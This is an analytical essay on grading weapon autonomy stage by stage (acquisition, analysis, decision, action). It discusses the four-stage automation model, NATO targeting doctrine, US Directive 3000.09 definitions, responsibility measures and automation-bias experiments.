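# Stage-by-stage autonomy profiles for weapons in the targeting process

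## The four stages of automation and the steps of targeting

A weapon's autonomy is how much of an attack it performs without a person. An attack involves searching an area, identifying what is there, choosing a target and striking it. Engineers can automate any of these steps and leave the rest to people. Most official definitions nevertheless give the whole weapon one label, while a stage-by-stage profile grades each step separately.

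Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, runs computer vision over drone video, satellite images and other intelligence to detect, classify and track objects. Analysts receive its annotations, and people then decide whether to strike and do so with a separate weapon. The international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats it as a standard case of software that informs a decision and applies no force. A fire-and-forget missile is nearly the reverse. A pilot finds an enemy aircraft, decides to attack it and launches the missile, which then tracks the target with its seeker and steers to it while the pilot turns away.

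Maven does a great deal of looking but no striking. The missile does little until someone has picked its target, then operates without help after launch. Comparing their autonomy with a single number requires weighing one kind of work against the other, and there is no obvious way to set the weights.

### The ten-level scale

The practice of rating automation with a single number owes a lot to research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors, in jobs such as searching for and recovering objects. They drew up a list of ten levels to describe how much of a task an operator might hand to the computer.

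In the wording that most later authors use, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then always reports to the person. At level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program calls for a report. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

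If the operator does nothing, the system takes no action at level 5 but proceeds at level 6. This is roughly the difference people mean when they describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop" of a weapon.

Maven is hard to place on the list, though, because every level concerns an option, a suggestion, an approval or an execution. The levels don't cover how a machine gathers data, or what it infers from them before there is anything to suggest. Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some surprise, that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

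### The four stages

That same year, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a replacement. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* kept the idea of levels but split up what the levels measure. They started from a simple picture of human information processing, in which a person senses something, perceives it and holds it in working memory, reaches a decision, and responds. They acknowledged that this grossly simplifies human psychology, in which the steps overlap. But each step has a counterpart that a machine can take over, and these counterparts became the model's four functions.

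Information acquisition means sensing and registering data. A radar that sweeps the sky under its own control automates a little of this stage. A system that also sorts contacts by priority automates more, and one that filters them automates still more, because the operator never sees what the filter removed.

Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data, such as predicting where a tracked object will go, combining several readings into one value, or identifying an object.

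Decision selection is the choice among possible actions. Identifying an object as a tank is analysis, while choosing to attack it is decision selection. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, the difference is that recommending or choosing an action requires a machine to embody some assumption, stated or hidden, about how to value the benefits and harms of the possible outcomes, whereas drawing an inference does not.

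Action implementation is the execution of the choice, with the machine taking the place of the operator's hand or voice.

At each stage automation can run from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can sit at a different point on each of the four. This is the feature that matters for weapons. Maven comes out high on acquisition and analysis and at or near zero on the other two stages. The missile comes out high on implementation, and a person makes the decision. (Its seeker also senses and analyses in flight, if only to keep hold of one aircraft, so even this simple case is less tidy than it looks.)

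The old ten levels fit some of the new stages better than others. The 2000 paper says they refer mainly to the choice of decisions and actions, which is a system's output, but designers can also automate its input. It is hard to say, for example, what a limited time to veto would mean for a radar sweep. The paper gives examples of low and high automation for the first two stages, but no numbered scale. Later users have often overlooked this gap. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) sorts the components of autonomous systems by the same four functions and summarises the accompanying scale as running from full human decision making at 1 to full computer decision making at 10, which would grade a sensor by decisions it does not make.

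Analysts of weapons also use the model for something other than its original purpose, which was to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. Designers were to judge each proposal first by its effect on the performance of the people involved, since automation changes what people do and does not simply remove their work, and then by the reliability of the machine and the consequences of a wrong action. That purpose does not guarantee that the four stages will describe an existing weapon well, or be a good basis for rules about it.

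### How armed forces arrive at a target

Most targeting in NATO forces is staff work. Ekelhof's central claim in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) is that targeting is a process, not an action, and she estimates that intelligence personnel perform roughly 85 to 90 percent of it. She drew on alliance doctrine, targeting courses and exercises, and interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

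The targeting process has two forms. The deliberate cycle is for targets that planners know about in advance, and NATO divides it into six phases. The commander first sets objectives and guidance, within limits set by the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body. In the second phase, staff develop, validate, nominate and rank possible targets, and in the third they match each one to a suitable means of attack. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. Ekelhof stresses that the phases overlap and feed back into one another.

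Suppose analysts notice a warehouse that may hold ammunition. Sari sets out what has to happen before anyone may bomb it:

1. Discovery. Analysts locate the building and mark it as an entity of interest. It has to belong to one of the broad sets of targets that the Council has already allowed.
2. Development. They describe the building, establish what it is for and assess how much it matters to the enemy. If the file meets the standard, the warehouse goes on a list of candidates, and reviewers check whether the intelligence is accurate and current.
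3. Validation. A further review considers whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would respect the rules of engagement. The outcome may be a place on the target list, a place on a restricted list, or a place on the list of things that nobody may strike.
4. Approval. Staff rank the validated targets against one another, work out which weapons would do, and weigh the expected harm to civilians. The approved targets go on a prioritised list that passes down to the units.
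5. Positive identification. Before firing, the crew must establish, by eye or by sensor, that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

On this account, people select the warehouse gradually rather than at any one moment. They narrow a pool of candidates by applying political, operational, legal and other criteria, several of them more than once.

Dynamic targeting handles targets that appear too late for the deliberate targeting cycle, such as a mobile rocket launcher that drives out of a tunnel. In the usual summary, a unit has to find the launcher, fix its position and identity, track it as it moves, target it (which covers choosing a weapon and getting approval), engage it and assess the effect. NATO adds "exploit" before "assess", to gather intelligence from the attack. Staff apply the same criteria as in deliberate targeting, but faster and less formally, and US doctrine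 accepts that they may know less about the target when they attack it.

The four stages of automation line up with these steps only roughly:

| Stage | Deliberate cycle | Dynamic sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Discovery; the crew's last look at the target | Find, track, assess |
| Information analysis | Development; positive identification | Fix, track, assess |
| Decision selection | Validation, ranking, approval | Target |
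| Action implementation | Execution of the mission | Engage |

Validation fits the table poorly, because finding that a warehouse is a military objective is a conclusion about the warehouse that comes before the choice to hit it. A larger mismatch is that the 2000 model runs once from sensing to acting, while the deliberate cycle returns to sensing and analysis after the decision, when the crew has to recognise the approved target. A weapon that recognises its own target is therefore automating the last of several analyses, after humans have already made many judgements. Sari expects this to hold for the foreseeable future, because a weapon carries far less sensing and computing power than a headquarters can call on. The weapon will do late tasks, such as matching an object against a target profile, the stored description of what the weapon may attack.

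Ekelhof draws the stronger conclusion that the debate should shift from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting. She is surely right that a study of the weapon alone misses most of the process. But the weapon's stages still deserve separate attention, if only because, when a weapon fires by itself, they come after the last point at which a person could have caught an earlier mistake.

### The American definitions

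Governments have mostly preferred labels. The most influential set comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". Activation is the point after which the weapon may attack without another human command. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. States at the UN still dispute which verbs a definition should use, and the draft text before them in June 2026 put "identify" before "select".

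A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), which reprints the directive with a commentary, Scharre regards the new definition of "specific target group" as the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. He led the working group that drafted the first version in 2012. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, so a weapon sent to attack four particular tanks on a road is semi-autonomous. A weapon sent to attack any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

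A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify possible targets by itself, point them out to the operator, prioritize the chosen ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator keeps control of the choice of target. In the terms of the 2000 model, the label restricts automation of decision selection and leaves the other three stages almost unrestricted. Two semi-autonomous weapons may therefore have little in common except that a person picked the target. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, similarly observes that the American categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

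The fire-and-forget missile also counts as semi-autonomous, provided its crew follows procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the operator's chosen targets in view when it switches on. If the crew launched the same missile towards a crowded stretch of sea without choosing a particular ship, it would probably not qualify. The way a weapon is used can therefore change its classification, even when the hardware is the same.

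These definitions are under revision. A national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). That put the deadline in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported. In late July the update was still pending, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the existing categories, which people routinely confuse with one another. The department does not appear to have published a new text by early December 2026, though it may have finished one. The latest public wording is from January 2023.

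### Weapons and decision-support systems

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover Maven. Maven is a decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but applies no force itself. Habsora, an Israeli decision-support system, reportedly cross-checks telecommunications, imagery and location data before it suggests a target to analysts, for instance to confirm that a suspect telephone is at a given address. Lattice, made by the American company Anduril, fuses data from many sensors to detect, track and classify objects. Sari distinguishes such systems from weapon systems because at least one layer of human decision stands between their output and any use of force.

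The line is clear in principle, but it doesn't show how much deciding happens in that layer. Sari notes that in some cases the software informs a choice that is still open, and that in others it may leave the operator with little to do except confirm, but both arrangements get the same label.

In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande point to software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets to hundreds of drones and decides what to strike and when. They argue that because the directive's test concerns who selects and engages targets, it should cover any software that does so, not only the drone that delivers the explosive. This seems right for software that launches weapons with nobody approving the strike, though the current wording may already cover that case, since a weapon system ordinarily includes the equipment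 a weapon needs to work. Their definition would change nothing where a person still approves each strike, because it too requires that the system act without further human intervention. Neither definition accounts for the hard case, in which approval has become a formality. A stage profile would at least record that a machine had done the searching and the analysis before the person was asked to agree.

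Whether that justifies four grades instead of one label depends on three questions. Does a four-part profile describe real weapons better than a single level does, given that the stages were devised for another purpose? Which stages matter most for legality and safety, so that a high grade there should worry people more than the same grade elsewhere? And how does the profile apply when the perceiving is done by a network trained on examples, whose makers never wrote rules for telling a tank from a truck?

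## How to build a stage profile for a weapon, and what theory says against it

Four grades are useful only if two analysts who look at the same weapon arrive at the same four, or can at least find out why they differ. For that, they need a fixed scale and a fixed order of work. The old ten levels are unsuitable because they fit only some of the stages. With a shorter scale, analysts can grade every stage by who does the task and whether anyone can still step in.

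| Grade | Meaning | Example: choosing a target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person does it | An officer picks one tank from several on a screen |
| 1 | The machine proposes and a person decides | Software recommends a tank and the officer accepts or refuses |
| 2 | The machine does it and a person can correct or stop it in time | The weapon picks a tank and an operator has a minute to cancel |
| 3 | The machine does it and no person can intervene | The weapon picks a tank after its radio link has closed |

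These grades are illustrative and have no official standing. Because of the words "in time", a launcher gets a 3 if it fires so soon after detecting something, such as half a second later, that its operator has a stop button but no real chance to press it.

The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the weapon, its mode and the mission. A profile describes one mode of use, never a product.
2. List the targeting tasks. The list covers everything that somebody or something has to do between the first search and the explosion, and it should include tasks that nobody does.
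3. Assign each task to a stage. The difficult border is between information analysis and decision selection, where the test is whether the task weighs one outcome against another.
4. Grade each task from 0 to 3, then give the stage the grade of whichever task does most to settle what gets hit.
5. Note whether each human contribution comes before or after activation.

The last step exists because people can shape an attack without watching it. "Meaningful human control" is the usual phrase for the human involvement an acceptable weapon should have, and some versions of the idea imply that a person must oversee the weapon while it operates. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, rejects that requirement and argues that control can also come from parameters people set beforehand, limits on deployment, and tying each deployment to a particular human decision. Hepworth, Assaad and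 colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, expect the human role to move from control to command as robots become more autonomous. Their model is mission command, the doctrine in which a commander states the purpose and the acceptable risk and leaves subordinates to work out the method.

What people do before activation matters a great deal in both arguments, but four grades alone would not record it. A weapon that its users had confined to one empty valley for ten minutes would get the same 3s as one they had released over a city for a week. But limits set in advance can cover only what somebody foresaw. If a bus turns into the valley in the eighth minute, it matters whether anyone can still intervene, so the record needs to include both the limits set before activation and people's ability to intervene afterwards.

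### A missile fired at a target a person has picked

A pilot using a short-range fire-and-forget missile sees an enemy aircraft, points the missile's seeker at it, waits for the seeker to lock on, and activates the weapon by launching it.

| Task | Who does it | Stage | Grade | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the aircraft | Pilot | Information acquisition | 0 | Before activation |
| Recognise it as hostile | Pilot | Information analysis | 0 | Before activation |
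| Decide to attack it | Pilot | Decision selection | 0 | Before activation |
| Launch | Pilot | Action implementation | 0 | At activation |
| Keep the aircraft in view | Seeker | Information acquisition | 3 | After activation |
| Tell it from flares and background | Seeker | Information analysis | 3 | After activation |
| Reconsider the attack | Nobody | Decision selection | None | After activation |
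| Steer and detonate | Missile | Action implementation | 3 | After activation |

The pilot's search, recognition and choice determine which aircraft the missile is meant to hit, so the first three stages get 0. The missile then steers itself, which determines whether it hits that aircraft, so the last stage gets 3. The profile is (0,0,0,3), with every human contribution made at or before launch.

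This result depends heavily on the rule in step 4. An analyst who instead gave each stage the highest grade among its tasks would write (3,3,0,3) for the same launch. There is a case for doing so, because a seeker that loses the aircraft and locks on to a flare or a friendly aircraft has changed the target with nobody able to object. Grading by the decisive task better describes how the weapon is supposed to work, while grading by the highest task better shows where it could fail. Anyone who publishes a profile should state the rule and keep the task list, because readers can't reconstruct either from the four numbers alone.

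In another mode, the pilot launches the same missile towards an area where enemy aircraft are likely to be, and the seeker switches on later and selects the first object that fits its target profile. The missile finds, recognises and picks out a particular aircraft after activation, and no one can intervene. Its stage profile becomes (3,3,3,3), although the hardware is identical.

The third of those 3s is open to dispute. A 3 seems fairer, with a note that people set the rule before launch, because the missile applied the pilot's rule to an aircraft the pilot had never seen. One could also say that the pilot decided to attack whatever was there and the missile merely carried out that decision. Analysts will probably disagree about cases like this more than any others, since nearly every autonomous weapon works from rules or training that people supplied in advance.

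### What a single number loses

Four stages with four grades each allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 profiles. Adding up the grades gives only 13 possible totals, from 0 to 12, so many different profiles share the same total. The middle total, 6, is the most common, with 44 profiles, while 0 and 12 have only one each.

Two of the 44 profiles are (3,3,0,0) and (0,0,3,3). The first could be a surveillance system that finds and identifies objects unaided and leaves everything else to people. The second could be a system in which human spotters find vehicles and mark the hostile ones on a map, and software then chooses which to hit and fires without a human veto. Most people would want quite different rules for the two.

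The first pattern also appears outside the military. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes REsCUE, a program that picks out unusual nonverbal behaviour during executive coaching sessions. On the ten-level scale it scores 10 for acquisition, 10 for analysis, and 1 for each of the other stages, because the coach decides what the behaviour means and what to do about it. On the shorter scale, this is roughly (3,3,0,0), which has the same sum as the profile of software that decides on its own to fire weapons.

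One profile is indisputably more automated than a different one only if its grade is at least as high at every stage. By this rule, (2,2,1,3) ranks above (1,2,0,3), but (3,3,0,0) and (0,0,3,3) can't be ranked. Mathematicians call this a partial order. About 30 percent of pairs can be ranked. At a single stage, 10 of the 16 ordered pairs of grades have a first grade no higher than the second. Over four stages, this gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 ordered pairs of profiles. Removing the 256 that pair a profile with itself leaves 9,744, out of 32,640 pairs of different profiles. No two of the 44 profiles with a total of 6 can be ranked, because a higher grade at one stage always comes with a lower one at another.

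Any scale that does rank them has to weight the stages. If the weights on the four stages are w₁ to w₄, the surveillance system scores 3(w₁ + w₂) and the firing software 3(w₃ + w₄), so the choice of weights determines which ranks higher. Equal weights are also a choice. An arms-control lawyer might give more weight to the last two stages, and an engineer who fears misidentification might give more to the second. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, describes an earlier framework that scores planning, learning, decision making and other dimensions separately, then combines them by formula into one normalised score. Such a score can look precise and still depend on a judgement about what matters.

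There are simpler summaries than a weighted sum, and each answers a different question:

| Profile | Sum | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,3), the missile | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (1,1,1,1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (3,3,0,0) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| (0,0,3,3) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| (2,2,2,2) | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| (3,3,3,0) | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| (3,3,3,3) | 12 | 3 | 3 |

The sum gives a rough idea of how much work people have handed over, but it assumes that every step up the scale is equally large, which nobody has shown. Suppose losing the power to intervene is such a big step that the top grade should count as 5 instead of 3. The total for (3,0,0,0) then rises from 3 to 5 and passes the total of 4 for (1,1,1,1), although people still do the same tasks as before.

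The maximum and the minimum remain valid under that kind of relabelling because they depend only on the order of the grades. The maximum is the grade of the stage where the machine works with the least supervision. This is useful for safety, but it distinguishes poorly between profiles, because 175 of the 256 have a maximum of 3. The minimum shows whether people still do at least one stage entirely themselves, which is close to what many people mean by keeping a human in the loop. It can be very misleading, though. In (3,3,3,0), a machine finds, identifies and chooses the target and a person pulls the trigger, yet the minimum is 0, the same as for a rifle.

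The American label works differently from all three. To count as autonomous, a weapon needs roughly a grade of 2 or 3 at both decision selection and action implementation. Sixty-four profiles meet that test. Such a threshold may work well for a yes-or-no rule, but it is an incomplete description of a weapon because it ignores the first two of the four stages.

### Formal studies of weapons

Very little published work applies the four-stage model, or any formal method of dividing tasks between people and machines, to weapons. Two studies clearly do so, but neither grades an in-service weapon at all four stages.

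Canellas and Haga (2015), in *Toward Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapons Systems through Function Allocation*, start from function allocation, the branch of engineering concerned with how to divide a team's work between people and machines. They rewrote several definitions of meaningful human control, along with the American weapon categories, as lists of functions, each assigned to a person or a machine. The prose versions are hard to compare. Article 36, a British campaign group, wanted operators to have adequate contextual information, while the International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted full contextual and situational awareness, and it is unclear how far these requirements differ. The lists showed that the proposed standards and the American categories conflict over one function, engagement, which the standards assign to a person and the categories assign to the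 weapon.

Canellas and Haga also used a sample military scenario to show how a machine can have the authority to carry out a function while a person is responsible for the result. A stage profile records only the authority. However, it distinguishes a machine that proposes an action from one that acts unless somebody objects, which Canellas and Haga could not do by assigning each function an owner.

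The other study uses the four stages directly. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) imagine a weapon that scans an area, detects every object in it and classifies each one as a "target" or as "noise", which resembles a target but should not be attacked. An operator sees the classification and has a separate source of information, such as a camera image when the machine relies on radio emissions. The operator always makes the final decision.

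Douer and Meyer wanted to know how much of the outcome is the operator's doing. They measured it with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, engaged or not engaged, and Y is the machine's classification. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the classification is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the operator's share is 0. If the outcome is unrelated to the classification, the share is 1. If the machine marks half of all objects as targets and the operator overrules it one time in twenty, equally often in each direction, the operator's share is about 29 percent. If the operator overrules it one time in a hundred, the share is 8 percent.

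How often a sensible operator will overrule the machine depends on which of them is better at telling targets from noise. Douer and Meyer measure this ability as the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and for noise. The operator's share is below 20 percent when the machine's ability is more than twice the operator's, and close to zero when it is more than three times. When the two are equal, the share is 40 to 60 percent if both are good and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the operator can already see.

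The operator's share rises, however, when the operator and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. An operator who cares far more than the designers did about hitting civilians will rely less on the machine, even if it is very accurate. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the machine is three times as good as the operator. The operator's share is under 10 percent when the two set similar thresholds for calling something a target, but it rises to 40 or 50 percent when the thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten.

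A low autonomy grade at decision selection therefore does not guarantee that the operator has much influence. The operator in the model has full authority to refuse but may still affect very little. Even this is a best case, because the calculation assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows the machine's general accuracy.

A large share on this measure is no sign of good judgement, since an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 percent. The formula also averages over all cases without regard to what is at stake, so an operator who approved a thousand strikes and stopped one on a school would score close to zero. A small share does show that the machine's classification nearly always determines the decision.

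Douer and Meyer also find that a weapon that waits for approval and one that proceeds unless the operator objects can get the same score. This is the difference between grades 1 and 2 on the four-grade scale. The scores match because their model leaves out time, so the operator has the same information in both cases and makes the same choice. The distinction still matters because it rests on how long the operator has to decide, and on what the weapon does if the operator is busy, asleep or dead.

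Some related works cover parts of this subject but don't build stage profiles. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* uses two accounts of real engagements to argue that the debate about meaningful human control is really about how roles are allocated between humans and autonomous systems. *Autonomous Systems*, a volume Williams and Scharre edited for NATO, has one chapter on the alliance's targeting process and another on choosing the level of autonomy. A stage profile is meant to connect those two subjects.

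### Other ways to divide the work

Armed forces already have their own four-part scheme, from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. He described fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and tries to do so faster than the enemy. The parts match the four stages almost one for one, though "orient" includes more of a person's background and expectations than information analysis does. But Boyd's scheme is about tempo and has no grades.

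In 2003, Ryan Proud, Jeremy Hart and Richard Mrozinski at NASA wrote a separate set of eight levels for each of Boyd's four parts, for engineers deciding how much autonomy to design into a crewed spacecraft. For observing, the levels run from a human who gathers and monitors all the data to a computer that gathers, filters and prioritises the data without displaying any. These levels give the first two stages the numbered scale that the 2000 model lacked. They are more useful than the four-grade scale for anyone who knows how a system works internally.

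Analysts of weapons seldom use eight levels at each of four stages. That would allow 4,096 profiles, and public information about a foreign missile won't support distinctions that fine. Pittman points out that existing measures of autonomy depend on knowing a system's goals, mission parameters and triggers, which an observer in the field doesn't know. Pittman's alternative compares a machine's visible actions with a table of human behaviour and scores how far the two sequences differ. An observer could learn something from this about how a drone flies, but not whether the drone or a distant operator had picked the target, so the method can't replace a profile. Pittman's objection also applies to profiles, because outsiders can often see that a weapon steered itself but usually have to take someone's word for who identified the target.

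The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a coarser division. It looks for autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions", which are selecting targets and attacking them. It counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selecting, so that one term covers three of the four stages. This suits a humanitarian body, because a government can't escape the definition by arguing that its weapon merely "identifies" targets. The drawback is that a weapon that searches by itself but leaves identification to a person is hard to tell apart from one that does the reverse.

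In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft from November, Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat the American and ICRC definitions as versions of one standard view, which they consider too broad for most purposes. It covers landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radars. Read literally, it could also cover a combat dog, or a chatbot that picks people online and targets them with propaganda posts. Lundgren and Wood also object to narrower definitions. Britain once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, which made it easy to declare that it had no autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition requires that a weapon be able to change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood argue that any such weapon would be illegal to use, so the definition settles the debate over autonomous weapons in advance.

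Lundgren and Wood propose a base definition with slots that users fill to suit their purpose. The base covers machine-based weapons that, when working properly and once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. One slot takes "autonomy of level n" and another takes "functions x, y, z", for which they suggest Boyd's loop or the dynamic targeting sequence. Others record whether the designers meant the weapon to kill and whether it attacks people or objects, and further terms cover such things as swarming, movement and cyber operations. Lundgren and Wood stress that it matters where the autonomy lies as well as how much there is. A machine that tracks something a person has already identified worries them much less than a machine that finds the target and hands the tracking to a person.

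That is very nearly the argument for a stage profile, and the profile could fill the two slots. It would also fix the formula, which has only one n for all the functions listed, although Lundgren and Wood say that a system may have different levels in different tasks. The wording has a second problem. The list of functions replaces "identify, select, and engage", so a missile that does nothing by itself except track would satisfy the refined definition of an autonomous weapon system but fail the base one. Refining a definition ought to narrow it, but this refinement can widen it. Keeping the base test and attaching the grades as a separate description would avoid the problem.

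The comparison also shows that a profile omits what the weapon attacks and where, which a serious assessment needs to record. The four grades describe only how an attack happens, so an interceptor that shoots down rockets and a gun that shoots people could both be (3,3,3,3). Lundgren and Wood treat the class of target as one of the central terms, with good reason, because machines can recognise a type of vehicle more easily than they can tell a fighter from a civilian.

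### Loops and dependence

The crew must identify a target again after a commander approves it, so a single grade for "information analysis" may have to cover two analyses done days apart by different people or machines.

The missile's profile is (0,0,0,0) before activation and (3,3,–,3) after, where the dash means that nobody reconsiders the attack in flight. Writing one row for each pass through the stages keeps both analyses visible but makes the record longer. If a safety assessment needs only one row, the row after activation should take priority, because that is when people have the least chance to correct a mistake.

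Repetition is harder to deal with. A weapon that patrols for six hours and compares 400 vehicles with its target profile gets the same grades as one that checks a single vehicle, even though one human decision now covers 400 machine analyses. Suppose every vehicle is civilian and each comparison has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match over the patrol is about 33 percent. The grades don't reflect this, and Boyd's loop doesn't help, because it doesn't show how many times the weapon repeats the cycle. A profile for any weapon that searches should state how long, and over what area, the weapon may operate on one activation.

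A deeper difficulty is that the stages depend on one another. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) presents them as sequential tasks, each of which needs the previous one to succeed. An officer who chooses among five "tanks" on a screen makes a human decision, which is graded 0. But if software produced the list and mislabeled a bus as a tank, the officer could choose the bus because of that error. An officer who had watched the road for an hour would have much more control over the decision, yet the grade would still be 0.

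Nobody should therefore read one grade without the others. No fixed set of weights can be right either, because the importance of the decision stage changes with who did the analysis. This is a bigger problem for single levels than for profiles, which at least keep the two stages separate. But a profile doesn't show whether the person had information from anywhere but the machine. Douer and Meyer found that people have a significant share in the outcome only when they bring something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. So the task list ought to have another column, probably its most valuable, for what the person doing each human task could see apart from the machine's output.

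### Work that people and machines do together

Some critics object to dividing the tasks at all. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues complain that function allocation, supervisory control, adjustable autonomy and several similar approaches all rest on levels of autonomy. They think what matters is interdependence, the ways people and machines need each other to get the work done. In a later article, Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich question whether levels of automation are a suitable tool for designers and propose coactive design instead. Its central technique is interdependence analysis, in which designers go through a job task by task and work out who can do each part, who could help, and what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other.

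For example, an operator might draw a box around a lorry on a video screen. Software keeps the box on the lorry as it moves, and the operator nudges it back whenever it drifts on to another vehicle. Tracking scores a 2 on the scale, which is accurate but incomplete. The safety of the arrangement also depends on whether the operator can see the drift on a small screen, whether the software shows when its track is uncertain, and whether a nudge takes effect before the missile arrives. Two weapons that both score a 2 could differ in all three respects, and an interdependence analysis would reveal those differences.

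This objection seems decisive for a designer, and nobody should build a control station from four numbers. But a government deciding which weapons to restrict needs to compare many weapons it knows little about, and a full analysis of joint work requires access to the equipment and its crews. The general model in the ResQu study could serve as a middle course, since it keeps the four stages but lets information pass between person and machine at each one. A profile can borrow from this by marking the tasks that neither the person nor the machine could do alone.

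Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also criticizes levels, but rejects the idea of partnership too. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates or "co-active partners", and names Johnson's work as the mistake to avoid. Shneiderman objects that the ten levels treat human control and automation as opposites, so that more of one must mean less of the other. A good camera, for example, automates a great deal and leaves the photographer in charge. Shneiderman therefore measures the two on separate axes and aims for designs that are high on both. Shneiderman also criticizes the four stages, taking their underlying message to be that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair, because the 2000 paper recommends judging each step of automation by its effect on people's performance and on safety.

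The complaint about opposites does apply to the four-grade scale, because the scale combines two quantities. From 0 to 2, the grades rise as the machine takes over more of the task. From 2 to 3, the machine does no more than before, but people lose the power to intervene. Shneiderman's chart places landmines in the corner for low automation and low human control. On the four-grade scale, a mine is (3,3,3,3), the highest possible profile, though its sensor may be a pressure plate. This profile correctly shows that nobody could have stopped the explosion, but high grades are a poor guide to how capable or technologically advanced a weapon is.

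Levels and profiles are also limited in what they can predict. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, one criticism that the engineer David Kaber discusses is that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, recall that methods for allocating functions depended on large amounts of quantified human performance data that designers could calibrate to a new system, and that a reviewer still found these methods hard to apply decades after the first one appeared. An analyst can write a profile such as (3,3,1,3) from a weapon's documents and a description of its crew's procedures, but needs measurements of people doing the task to estimate how often the person at the third stage would catch a mistake.

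## Experiments on people aided at different stages

Experimenters can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes by having volunteers do a task with an aid that is set to give bad answers on some trials. They then count how many of the bad answers the volunteers fail to catch. If one version of the aid supplies information and another recommends what to do, comparing the counts shows whether the stage being automated affects how many mistakes people miss.

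Most of these experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. The bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine raised no alarm, as when a crew overlooks an incoming missile because its display stayed empty. It also leads to errors of commission, which put the wrong people under attack. These occur when a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when a crew fires at an airliner because the display labeled it hostile.

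### Targeting aids that are sometimes wrong

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury published an experiment in which students identified and engaged aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo summarise the result in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007). An aid gave the students either status information about a target or a recommendation about what it was, and both versions were sometimes wrong. Errors did more harm in the recommendations than in the status information, which left participants to reach the decision themselves.

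Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman reported a more realistic version in 2007, again with students. Their simulation showed a map with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly unit to attack it, using one of four aids:

| Aid | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with data such as distances |
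| Low decision automation | All the pairings, in order of priority |
| Medium decision automation | The best three pairings |
| High decision automation | The single best pairing |

The aids were correct 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other. When an aid was right, participants chose more accurately, and they gained most from the aid that showed only the single best pairing. Reliable decision aids also made them faster. When an aid was wrong, accuracy fell steeply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. The drop was larger at 80 percent reliability than at 60 percent. People who seldom see an aid make a mistake have less reason to check for one, so a more reliable aid can leave them more vulnerable to its remaining mistakes.

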